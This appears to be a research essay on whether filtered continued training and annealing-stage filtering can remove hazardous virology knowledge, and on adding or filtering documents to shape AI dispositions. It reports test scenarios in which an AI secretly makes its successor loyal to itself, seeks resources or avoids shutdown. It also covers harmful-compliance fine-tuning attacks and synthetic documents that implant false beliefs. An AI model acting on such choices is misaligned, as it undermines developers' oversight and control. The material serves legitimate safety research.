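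loss on other text = a × loss on old corpus + b × loss on new corpus

The numbers a and b depend on the text, not on the learning rate or the length of training. If virology followed this rule, changing those settings could move its loss only together with the two general losses. When the new corpus is a filtered copy of the old one, those two losses are almost the same, so the virology loss could change very little independently of them. The rule is only an approximation. Wang, Tissue and colleagues warn that it may fail for other corpora, and they did not test it on a deliberately removed subject.

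### An example with two learning rates

The same researchers fitted a formula for the loss at any point in a continuation. They pretrained models on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and continued training on Knowledge Pile, a more specialised corpus. Without replay, one of their fits for the loss on FineWeb is

loss = 3.067 + 0.480 × (S₁ + S₂)^−0.51 − annealing terms + shift

shift = 0.265 × (1 − (1 + 99.35 × S₂)^−β)

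S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all pretraining steps, and S₂ is the same sum for the continuation. The term with both sums falls as training goes on, regardless of the text. The annealing terms lower the loss when the learning rate falls and raise it when the rate rises, and their effect builds up over roughly the next thousand steps. The shift is the rise in loss from no longer training on the old corpus.

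For example, a pretraining run of 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, falling steadily to zero over the last 8,000 steps, would have an S₁ of 7.2 and a loss of 3.193. If training then continues for 10,000 steps, or 40 billion tokens at their batch size, with a short warm-up and a cosine decay to zero, the average rate is half the peak. S₂ is therefore 1.0 for a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.1 for a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The annealing terms for the continuation nearly cancel because the rate starts and ends at zero.

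The example needs two assumptions that don't come from the published fit. The first is that β = 0.5. The second is that the topic is affected by a tenth of the measured shift and general text by none of it. The topic's share is small because the measured shift comes from replacing the whole corpus, whereas filtered continuation leaves out only the topic and keeps related text. For simplicity, the topic and general text start with the same loss.

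| Peak learning rate | General loss | Target loss | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before continuation | 3.1934 | 3.1934 | |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1922 | 3.2107 | 0.0185 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1821 | 3.2060 | 0.0239 |

At the higher rate, the target loss is slightly lower, although the shift is larger. The model has learned more from the retained text, and some of this helps with virology too. Raising the rate tenfold improves selectivity only from 0.0185 to 0.0239, or from 0.0101 to 0.0160 with β = 0.2. By comparison, the losses of Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on medical articles differed by 0.21.

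These numbers depend on the assumed share of a tenth, which nobody has measured for a filtered topic. If the share were a half, selectivity would be five times as large. The formula also poorly predicts the effect of small amounts of replay. With its published constants, 1% replay reduces the shift by only about 0.1%, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that it reduced forgetting by half to two-thirds.

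### Would a longer run help?

In this formula, most of the shift comes early, so training for longer adds fairly little. At the higher learning rate, 1,250 steps (5 billion tokens) produce 81% of the shift that 10,000 steps produce when β = 0.5, and 67% when β = 0.2, with one-eighth of the compute.

A longer run can even reverse the effect. According to Wang, Tissue and colleagues, the loss on the old corpus may keep rising, rise and then fall part of the way back, or rise at first and finish below its starting value. They expect the last outcome when the two corpora are similar or the original pretraining was too short. Filtered web text is about as similar to the original corpus as a new corpus can be, so in a long filtered continuation the loss on virology text might rise at first and then fall as the model gets better at predicting text in general.

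They also expect the loss after a very long continuation to approach that of a model trained from scratch on the new corpus. For filtered continuation, that would mean a gap closure of 1. But they extrapolated this from a fitted curve and did not observe it. Even if the two models' predictions matched, that would not show that the knowledge was gone.

The best argument for a long run at a high learning rate is slow drift, which a formula for the loss may miss. In Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar, a tenfold higher learning rate made the drift about a hundred times faster, and the same may hold in a language model. Training on retained text would keep repairing the model's general abilities, as would the final decay of the learning rate, but nothing would repair its knowledge of virology.

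Using a high learning rate is the most plausible way to make continued training selective. But like damaging the weights with noise and then repairing them, it would need a lot of retained text to restore the useful knowledge it disturbs. It could also wreck the model, as Zhou's harshest recipe did.

There seems to be no general answer to how much a model forgets during continued training. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reviews earlier studies, some of which found substantial forgetting while others found that models kept their knowledge well. It concludes that forgetting depends on the training conditions and is not inevitable.

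### Topics learned throughout pretraining

How the model first learned a topic also matters, and continued training can't change how that happened. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then taught it music notation and writing about music, and finally trained it on 200 million tokens of chemistry. In some versions, they also mixed part of the music data into pretraining.

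They continued the music stage until the models stopped improving, so all of them ended it with nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it. The order mattered even when every model saw each piece of music data exactly once. Models that saw more of it in pretraining did worse on music right after the music stage but better after the chemistry stage. Some early exposure also helped when they replaced music or chemistry with instruction data, and in models with a billion parameters.

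To explain this, Feng and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network. Some of its features, meaning directions in the input that it can respond to, are shared by all the data, and others occur only in the specialised data. A network of this kind learns strong features first and barely learns those below some threshold. If the specialised data makes up a share α of pretraining and its own feature has strength β there, the effective strength is

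effective strength = α × β

Without early exposure, α is zero and the network never learns a separate feature for the specialised data. In the specialised stage it then has to change the shared features to fit that data, and later training on other data reverses those changes. With early exposure, the network does learn a separate feature. Later data doesn't activate that feature, so the gradient along it is exactly zero and the knowledge stays, like the weight y in the two-weight example.

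Virology is protected in this way because it appears in a base model's training data throughout pretraining. The analysis assumes that specialised features are completely separate from the rest, which is unlikely to be true in a real language model, but the experimental results are consistent with its conclusion. They also support the suspicion that benchmarks with invented facts overstate forgetting.

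*Mix Early, Forget Less* reports very similar results when relevant data makes up a few per cent of pretraining. It finds that using replay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, in continued training reduces forgetting further. Feng and colleagues found the same in the specialised stage, though at a billion parameters replay mainly helped to preserve general ability. A developer who wants the model to forget would leave out dropout, but replay is harder to leave out because the retained text in filtered continuation itself acts as replay.

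*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from DatologyAI, examines the general knowledge that a model loses when it specialises. Models that had seen the specialised data in pretraining started closer to it, so they needed less adjustment and forgot less about everything else. Later replay did not make up for this advantage. The same reasoning applies to filtered continuation, where the model is already well adjusted to the retained text at the start.

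### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have continued training a released model on a corpus filtered for hazardous knowledge and then tested the model for that knowledge, though one may exist under another name. O'Brien and colleagues and Glarou and Jaggi instead compare training from scratch on filtered data with other safeguards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* sorts safeguards into those that prevent an ability from developing during pretraining and those that remove it afterwards. Filtered continuation fits neither group well, since it filters the training data but is applied after pretraining.

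A rough substitute may already be available, because Ibrahim and colleagues have published checkpoints for most of their models. The Pile includes medical abstracts and papers from PubMed. SlimPajama's seven sources do not include PubMed, though its web pages certainly contain some medicine. Both corpora include Wikipedia. Someone could measure the loss on PubMed and on Wikipedia before and after the continuation on SlimPajama. If the loss rose much more on PubMed than on Wikipedia, a long continuation at a high learning rate can be selective to some degree. If the two losses rose by similar amounts, most of the forgetting in the replay table came from the general change of corpus. Neither result would show whether the medical knowledge had gone, but the same checkpoints could be used for a relearning test.

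## Filtering only the last stage of pretraining

Most developers already put every model they build through a long continuation called annealing, in which they raise the learning rate again and train the nearly finished model on selected text until the rate falls to zero. Filtering only this text would give them a filtered continuation of tens of billions of tokens at almost no extra cost.

### How annealing works

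As in any continued training, the weights settle and the loss drops when the learning rate falls again. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* tests how much depends on this last phase. The researchers pretrained models with four different peak learning rates for 300 billion tokens, then lowered the rate to zero over another 50 or 100 billion. Higher rates led to a worse loss during pretraining, but the training losses were equivalent after the decay.

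Developers save much of their best text for this phase. In the 100-billion-token mixture that *Olmo 3* describes, about 58% of the text is synthetic, including mathematics, code and questions with answers. Web pages make up 27.5% and scientific papers 5%. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer open model annealed on the same mixture, with a learning rate that falls linearly from 2 × 10⁻⁴. Its developers annealed three copies on slightly different versions of the mixture and averaged their weights, which gave a better model than any of the three.

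O'Brien and colleagues annealed their models on 50 billion tokens. Half of these came from web pages the models hadn't seen, 23% from scientific papers, 17% from a collection of instructions with answers, and most of the rest from Wikipedia. They used more science than the OLMo 2 developers had, so that the unfiltered model would do well enough on the virology questions for a filter to make a visible difference. A virology filter therefore probably has more to remove from this mixture than from Olmo 3's, which leans towards mathematics and code.

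Even a small amount of text can have a measurable effect at this stage. To test a dataset, the Olmo 3 developers anneal one model on five billion tokens of it mixed with five billion tokens of web text, and compare it with a model annealed on ten billion tokens of web text alone. Ten billion tokens is about 0.2% of the model's pretraining text. Someone could test a filter the same way, by annealing one copy of a model on ordinary web text and another on web text without virology.

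### How much a late document counts

Raising the learning rate again doesn't by itself give the last documents extra weight. O'Brien and colleagues list the same peak rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, for both pretraining and annealing. The learning rates summed over all steps come to about 18.6 for pretraining and 1.8 for annealing. Annealing therefore accounts for 8.8% of the total, slightly less than its 9.1% share of the tokens. Any extra weight must come from the choice of text or from how little training follows to overwrite it.

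Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how long the effect of a single document lasts. They repeated the 50-billion-token annealing stage of OLMo 2 1B, replacing some of the original text with 7,814 other documents. They chose each document at random from a pair similar in source, length and difficulty. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, had already published a model trained on the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, and Banaei and colleagues used it as the control.

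Training the model once on a new document raised the document's log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token, compared with its partner. The table shows how this gain depended on when the model was trained on the document. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Time of reading | Gain soon afterwards | Share left at the end | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 of 23,852 updates | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
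| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

A document near the start of annealing had a large effect because the learning rate was still high, but most of that effect then faded, while the smaller effect of a document near the end mostly lasted. These differences nearly cancelled, so a document's position within annealing hardly mattered. The true shares of the effect left at the end are somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because Banaei and colleagues had a checkpoint only every 1,000 updates and missed the moment when the effect was greatest.

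The stage of pretraining probably matters more. The learning rate is also high early in pretraining, but a document seen then is followed by trillions of tokens instead of a few tens of billions. Banaei and colleagues inserted nothing that early, so we don't know how large the difference is. They did put both models through the full official instruction training afterwards, and 89% of the average effect remained.

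The inserted text also affected documents that the model never read. About 61 million of the inserted tokens, only 0.12% of the annealing text, came from scientific papers on the arXiv preprint server. Other arXiv papers, which Banaei and colleagues had held out, gained 0.042 per token, more than the additional 0.023 that a paper gained when the model read it. Some of the gain on held-out papers may come from their formatting, but it suggests that a late topic filter would withhold more than the wording of individual documents.

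### Withholding a topic and removing it

A filter on the annealing mixture could reduce a model's knowledge of virology by withholding text that would have taught it new facts or refreshed old ones. Training on the remaining text might also remove what the model learned earlier in pretraining. A count of tokens shows that withholding can have a considerable effect even when this training removes almost none of that earlier knowledge.

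With its most lenient setting, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. If the flagged documents were of average length, they contained about 4.7 billion tokens in pretraining and 1.0 billion in annealing. Annealing would then supply 18% of the virology text, although it supplies only 9% of all text. (By the strict keyword list, which also catches a lot of harmless biology, the share would be 10%.)

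Suppose that a model's knowledge of virology grows in proportion to the amount of virology text it is trained on, and that a token in annealing adds twice as much knowledge as one in pretraining. Both assumptions are invented for illustration. In the numbers below, one unit is the knowledge gained from a billion virology tokens in pretraining. Gap closure compares each model with one trained on no virology text.

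| Virology filtered out of | Learned in pretraining | Learned in annealing | Total | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 4.7 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Annealing only | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 | 0.30 |
| Pretraining only | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| Both stages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Filtering only the annealing mixture closes 30% of the gap without removing anything the model knew when annealing began. If annealing also overwrote 2% of what the model learned in pretraining, the total would fall from 4.7 to 4.6 and gap closure would rise only to 31%. Nearly all of the difference between the finished models would still be virology that the model never learned, but someone who compared them might conclude that filtered text had erased nearly a third of its virology.

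Gap closure would be 0.18 if late tokens counted the same as early ones, and 0.46 if they counted four times as much. It would be lower if the model learns less from the last billion tokens on a subject than from the first billion, which seems likely.

This gives developers a reason to keep a checkpoint from before annealing. A finished model has already trained on the virology in the annealing mixture, so continued training can't withhold it. Annealing again from the earlier checkpoint on filtered text would take about 9% of the compute of a full run, and the new model would have trained on perhaps a fifth less virology.

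The evidence for removal is weaker. The effect of Banaei and colleagues' early documents faded by about four-fifths, which looks like removal, but this happened during training on an ordinary mixture not filtered by topic. The model had also trained on most of those documents only once, whereas knowledge of virology builds up throughout pretraining and is probably more durable.

Information may remain in a model even after its effect has faded. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a one-weight model. One training example pulls the weight towards either 1 or −1, and all the others pull it towards 0. Each later step multiplies the weight by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, only 12% of the effect is left after twenty such steps, but you can still tell from the weight's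 sign which of the two examples the model saw.

This case also shows a weakness in defining erasure by relearning speed. Because the weight is so small, the model would start relearning from almost the same point as a model that had never seen the example, and would learn it hardly any faster. A relearning test would count the example as erased, even though the model still contains its information.

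Rosati and colleagues then varied when a fixed block of data appeared in training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. When they retrained the models on that block, the models tended to recover faster the later it had appeared. Keeping a topic out of the last stage may therefore make it slower to relearn, even if the model still holds much of what it learned before.

### Filters in both stages

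O'Brien and colleagues combined two filters across the two stages. The strict filter is again the keyword list alone, and the lenient one adds the classifier. The last column is the average of four general tests.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
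| Strict | Lenient | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

All four filtered models scored between 33.99% and 36.75% on multiple choice and between 24.44% and 26.77% on cloze, well below the unfiltered model. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data for all four. The table has no model with filtering only in annealing, so it doesn't show what late filtering achieves by itself. It also doesn't show the effect of filtering pretraining alone.

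After the same pretraining, the choice between the strict and lenient annealing filters had no clear effect on scores. Following strict pretraining, the strict annealing filter gave a score 1.4 points higher on multiple choice and 2.3 points lower on cloze than the lenient one. Following lenient pretraining, it was 1.5 points higher on multiple choice and 0.6 points lower on cloze. The standard error is about 2 points. The lack of a clear effect is unsurprising, because both filters remove the documents that the classifier labels as being about the topic. They differ in their treatment of biology that it labels as harmless.

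A strict late filter may lower performance on general tests. Models with the lenient annealing filter scored higher on average than those with the strict one, by 2.4 points after strict pretraining and 1.2 points after lenient pretraining. Most of the difference came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues describe only one model for each combination, so we can't rule out chance.

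### A direct test of late filtering

O'Brien and colleagues have released the materials for a direct test: the finished models, the filter, the annealing mixture, and the unfiltered model as it stood after 500 billion tokens, before annealing. A researcher could anneal that checkpoint on the filtered mixture and use the finished unfiltered model as the control. At the rate of the original runs, this would take about 1,400 H100 hours, or 11 hours on 128 chips. Nobody seems to have published such a run.

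The result would also help to separate withholding from removal, because O'Brien and colleagues have released the checkpoint pretrained on strictly filtered text too. The effect of withholding is

withheld = score with no filter − score with a filter in annealing only

For removal, the researcher would compare the models pretrained with and without virology, both before and after annealing on the same filtered mixture:

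removed = gap between the two before annealing − gap between the two afterwards

Any improvement that annealing brings to both models equally, such as more familiarity with exam questions, cancels out.

Suppose that before annealing, the checkpoint pretrained on unfiltered text scored 31% on cloze and the one pretrained on filtered text scored 23%, a gap of 8 points, and that annealing on filtered text raised the first to 32%. Those three scores are invented, but the finished model with a strict filter in both stages did score 24.44%. The gap after annealing would therefore be 7.56 points, only 0.44 points smaller than before. The finished unfiltered model scored 36.34%, so filtering the annealing data would have withheld 4.34 points. A relearning test would still be needed to show whether the 0.44 points were erased or suppressed.

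The opposite run, annealing the filtered checkpoint on the unfiltered mixture, would show how much virology a model can learn in the last stage alone. If the model learned a lot, filtering that stage would be important even for developers who had filtered all the earlier data.

### Starting safety interventions at different times

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of changes to the training data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, and each run took roughly 5,000 H100 hours. The changes were mainly added documents. Some were harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers. Others were conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

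For one set of models, they also inserted a special tag into harmful passages. SafeBeam, a method for generating text more safely, writes several possible continuations at once and drops those in which the model assigns a high probability to the tag coming next.

The interventions began at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they began, a model trained only on text rated safe. The table shows how much training remained when they began, the score on TriviaQA (a test of factual knowledge), and the average score on seven ability tests, including TriviaQA.

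| Start of interventions | Tokens of training after the start | TriviaQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 12.7% | 37.2% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 5.8% | 35.6% |
| Never | 0 | 6.0% | 36.1% |

With ordinary sampling, the base models that started the interventions at 20% or 60% were the least likely to continue harmful prompts, and the model trained only on safe text was the most likely. Starting partway through also worked best after instruction training. When Sam and colleagues trained the models further on school mathematics, which can weaken safety behaviour, the models with a 20% start stayed safest. With SafeBeam, starting immediately usually worked better, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. But SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60% against prompts with an ending optimised to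 defeat the model's safeguards.

The model trained on safe-only data, without the rewritten pages and refusals, was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling, so the better results of the others must come from those additions. Leaving out harmful text did not teach the model to decline harmful requests. Sam and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models trained without harmful text understand it less well and are more likely to comply with harmful requests.

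The best starting time is harder to establish, because a later start also means fewer added documents. Sam and colleagues argue that timing itself matters, since more of these documents did not always make a model safer. But safety might peak at a moderate number of added documents, regardless of timing. To separate these explanations, they would need to train every model on the same number of added documents and vary only the point in training at which those documents appear.

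None of these models tests late filtering, because none trained on the harmful pages in their original form before the safe-only data began. The same is true of the models Glarou and Jaggi trained with the borrowed starting times of 0%, 20% and 60%. To test late filtering, a run would begin on ordinary web text and switch to safe-only text after 20% or 60% of the tokens, with no rewritten pages or refusals at any point.

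## Adding documents and removing them: effects on dispositions

Like Sam and colleagues, Tice and colleagues varied when they added documents to the training data, but their documents were about AI systems. They tested how each model would act in situations where it had to choose between its developers' interests and its own.

### Scenarios with two answers

Tice and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The aligned action is the one the developers would want. The misaligned action gives the AI some advantage, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

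The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action. The researchers asked each question in eight versions, combining four wordings with both orders of the options, and averaged the results. A model that ignored the content and always picked the first option would therefore score 50%.

Tice and colleagues filtered documents by keyword. Their filter removed any document containing certain terms, such as the name of an AI company, "large language model" or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous" or "kills". They designed the filter to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of text about machines in conflict with people, and accepted that it would remove much harmless text too. The filtered models therefore saw little discussion of AI of any kind,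 good or bad.

For the additive models, other language models wrote synthetic news articles, research papers, lectures and fiction about the scenarios. Each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcasts had about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and explains why it rejected the alternative, and about as many in which an AI takes the misaligned action. The other 1,503 questions, based on the textbook, had no documents of their own, so they test whether the effect carries over to new scenarios.

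The table gives misalignment rates for base models whose data the researchers changed from the start of pretraining.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned examples | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Unfiltered, with aligned examples | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered, with aligned examples | 4.2% | 4.0% |

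Filtering lowered the rate on article questions from 45% to 31%, while adding aligned examples instead lowered it to 9%. On textbook questions, filtering lowered the rate from 40% to 22%, and adding aligned examples lowered it to 6%. Doing both gave the lowest rates, but they were only a few percentage points below those from adding aligned examples alone.

The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from a model that ignores the content, and this model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. The 45% therefore doesn't mean that it favored power on nearly half the questions. Some of the improvement in the other models may come from choosing consistently based on content.

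Filtering did not improve behaviour on every test. On a personality questionnaire, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned too little about how AI systems behave, so its answers were closer to random.

### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also tried two ways of adding the documents late. In one, they spread 500 million tokens of synthetic text through the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In the other, they trained the finished unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half from the same synthetic documents and half replayed from midtraining. At their batch size, this took only about 240 steps. They raised the learning rate to the midtraining peak of 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, then lowered it to zero.

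All the models then went through the same post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions. It used about two million example conversations, then more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows misalignment rates on the article questions before and after post-training. The last column covers models whose instructions began "You are an AI assistant", which is closer to how the researchers prompted the base models.

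| Change to the training data | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, addressed as an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Filtered throughout | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% |
| Aligned examples in continuation | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
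| Misaligned examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned examples in continuation | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% |

In the base models, the short continuation had a larger effect than adding aligned examples throughout training, although it used only an eleventh as much synthetic text. After post-training, the two were nearly level, at 15.2% and 13.2%. Generating the half a billion synthetic tokens for the continuation would cost only about $250, since the researchers paid about $500 for a billion.

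No control run continued training on replayed text alone, but the two continuations serve as controls for each other. They had the same length, learning rate and amount of replay, yet their misalignment rates ended up 73 points apart, so the content of the documents must account for the difference.

Adding documents late in training did not always have the same effect as including them from the start. With misaligned examples throughout training, the post-trained model was less misaligned than the unfiltered one (26.9% against 34.9%). Adding the same kind of documents in the continuation made it more misaligned (45.7%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. A researcher who used the continuation to save compute would therefore have wrongly predicted the direction of the effect in pretraining.

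Adding aligned documents somewhat reduced general ability. After post-training, the average score on seven ability tests was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.48 for the filtered one, 0.45 with aligned examples throughout, and 0.47 with either late method. Tice and colleagues describe scores on MMLU, the general exam, as largely consistent, but both unfiltered models with late aligned examples fell from 0.53 to 0.47. Late training alone doesn't explain this drop, since the scores with late misaligned examples were 0.53 and 0.52, and the filtered model scored 0.52 both times when the researchers added aligned examples late. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

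### Why adding has the larger effect

The calculation for a single training step shows why documents are easier to add late than to take away. Let m be the margin, the score a model gives the aligned action minus the score it gives the misaligned one. The probability of the aligned action is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

When the model trains on a document in which an AI takes the aligned action in the same situation, the margin changes by about

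change in m ≈ η × (1 − p) × |gradient of m|²

where η is the learning rate. Nothing on the right-hand side can be negative, so every such document raises the margin, though by less and less as p approaches 1.

A document filtered out of continued training contributes nothing to the update, and the effects of similar documents from earlier in training remain in the weights. There is no particular reason to expect the rest of the batch, such as a recipe or a football report, to move the margin up or down.

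Filtering from the start has more effect because it keeps out text that would push the model towards misaligned actions throughout training. The filtered model's misalignment rate was 14 points lower than the unfiltered model's, even though none of its data had been chosen to push it towards the aligned action. It presumably relied on what it had learned from text about how people behave, including their honesty and ambition.

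Converting the misalignment rates into margins gives a rough comparison of the effect sizes. If every question had the same margin m, a rate of 44.7% would correspond to m = 0.21, the filtered model's 30.9% to 0.80, and the 0.9% after the aligned continuation to 4.70. Filtering the whole corpus raised the margin by 0.59, while 240 steps of training on added documents raised it by 4.49, nearly eight times as much.

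The continuation therefore doesn't imitate filtering. With the filtered-from-scratch model as the reference, its gap closure would be (44.7 − 0.9) / (44.7 − 30.9), or about 3.2, which is well past the effect of removing AI discussion. The model changed this much without losing any knowledge of misbehaving AI systems. Many of the aligned documents describe the misaligned option in detail before the AI rejects it.

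The earlier calculation for a rare topic suggests that continued training on filtered text alone would make the content of the removed documents slightly less likely. This effect would be about a tenth as strong as the opposite effect of training on the removed text. It would apply to everything in those documents, including neutral and favourable accounts of AI, rather than to the misaligned action in particular.

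### Would a filtered continuation change dispositions more easily than facts?

There is a good argument that continued training would change dispositions more easily than knowledge. In scenarios that test dispositions, most aligned actions involve telling the developers something, accepting their decision or turning down extra power, so one change in the weights could move thousands of answers in the same direction. The correct answers to virology questions share no such feature. One is an animal and another is a protein, so a change that makes the first more likely needn't affect the second.

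If the margins on different questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a misalignment rate of 44.7% means an average margin of 0.133. The table uses this assumption to show what different changes would do and how much a common direction matters.

| Change in the margins | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| All rise by 0.1 | 40.8% |
| All rise by 0.5 | 26.3% |
| Half rise by 0.5 and half fall by 0.5 | 45.3% |

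A small rise on every question changes the rate noticeably, while changes of 0.5 in both directions alter many answers but hardly move the rate. If a filtered continuation produces only small changes, they should therefore be easier to see in a disposition than in a test of facts, provided they go in the same direction. Answers to factual questions can also move together, as in the collapse that Palit and colleagues observed, but that happened when the new answers were concentrated in one region.

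The argument shows that dispositions are easier to change, but the training text still has to contain something that changes them. In the detoxification experiments, the closest evidence, the clean web pages gave the model a mild style to imitate. Web text that never discusses AI contains no examples of an AI making a choice, so it gives the model no comparable behavior to imitate.

Tice and colleagues describe no continued training on filtered text alone, in either their main experiments or the appendices. Some of their continued training runs started from the filtered model, but these also added aligned documents. We therefore have no measurement of how much leaving out AI text late in training would shift these choices. It is reasonable to conjecture that it would shift them more than it shifts factual knowledge, but there is less reason to think the shift would be large.

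The experiment would be easy to run with existing models. The unfiltered models used by Tice et al. and O'Brien et al. share a pretraining run and differ only from midtraining onwards. A researcher could train each one for another billion tokens, once on ordinary text and once on text without the relevant topic, which is AI for the first model and virology for the second. Both groups also trained a model from scratch on filtered data, which can serve as the reference. The four continuations would take less than 150 chip-hours in total and would show whether gap closure is larger for a disposition than for facts.

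The researcher would need a finer measure than the misalignment rate. Across the eight versions of the questions, the standard error was about 2 points for the unfiltered model and 1 point for the filtered one. A gap closure of 0.1 would change the rate by only 1.4 points. Measuring the probability the model assigns to each action would reveal smaller changes than recording only its final choice.

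### Filtering for facts and for behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues also tested their suspicion that filtering works less well against tendencies than against precise knowledge. They used two models with 1.7 billion parameters from another team, which had trained one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and had taught both to follow instructions.

The researchers then tried to make both models comply with harmful requests. When they trained the models on 3,900 examples of compliance, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When they put such examples in the prompt instead, the filtered model was considerably less resistant. The filtered virology models, by contrast, had resisted much longer training.

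This fits their suspicion, but the two experiments differ in model size, filter and type of attack, so comparing them doesn't isolate the difference between facts and behaviour. The result from Tice and colleagues complicates that suspicion a little, because filtering did lower the misalignment rate, though it had much less effect than adding examples.

Adding documents was also largely ineffective in one test of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models on replies that complied with harmful requests but gave wrong instructions, hoping to make the models useless to an attacker. The poor result isn't very surprising given the calculation above, since each reply also pushed the models towards complying.

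### False biology documents

If added documents can change a disposition so easily, false documents might also replace unwanted facts. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (April 2025), Wang, Griffin and colleagues had a language model write many documents that took a false claim for granted, then trained the target model on them. Their tests suggested that this could instil all but the most implausible claims, and they included a small demonstration of using it for unlearning.

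O'Brien and colleagues tried the idea on a whole subject. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the 24,453 papers that accompany the virology benchmark. The first changed numbers, names and technical terms so that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The second replaced the specialised content with jumbled school biology, and an example in the instructions described the anthrax bacterium as a "mitochondrial virus". They then mixed the false papers into the annealing data.

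O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing evidence that adding false papers worked better than filtering alone. The papers made models slightly slower to relearn the subject, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, they gave no benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the answers easier to guess. The researchers also suspect that rewriting each paper separately failed to teach the models a coherent false account of the subject.

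Later work supports the idea that coherence matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, gives a model beliefs that pass their tests of depth. To see which properties of the documents matter, they started with poor documents that contradicted each other, supported the false claim only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude revise different features. They found that consistency and direct support for the claim mattered much more than realism. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, and the same change may also have hurt O'Brien and colleagues' second version.

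A small calculation shows why consistency matters. Suppose a model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the training text. It has read 100 documents that say rodents carry hantaviruses and now reads 300 false ones.

| False documents | Probability of "rodents" | Most likely false answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 name beetles | 25% | 75% |
| They name 100 animals, three times each | 25% | 0.75% |

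In the first case, the model now answers "beetles". In the second, "rodents" is still by far the most likely answer. If the model was never trained on text saying that rodents carry hantaviruses, as after filtering, it guesses both before and after training on the inconsistent documents.

The number of documents also differed greatly. Spread evenly over the benchmark's 1,273 questions, the rewritten papers would come to about 19 per question, while Tice and colleagues had about 2,800 documents per scenario. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports using 10,000 documents for each false fact in its standard training. At that rate, covering every question in the virology benchmark would take about 12.7 million documents. This is feasible, since Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million, but a real subject contains far more facts than its benchmark covers.

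The failure of the false papers doesn't prove that added documents can't change what a model knows. Each false fact seems to need its own large and consistent set of documents, while the aligned examples could all reinforce the same few habits. O'Brien and colleagues also added the false papers to filtered data, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether such documents could suppress knowledge that a model already has.

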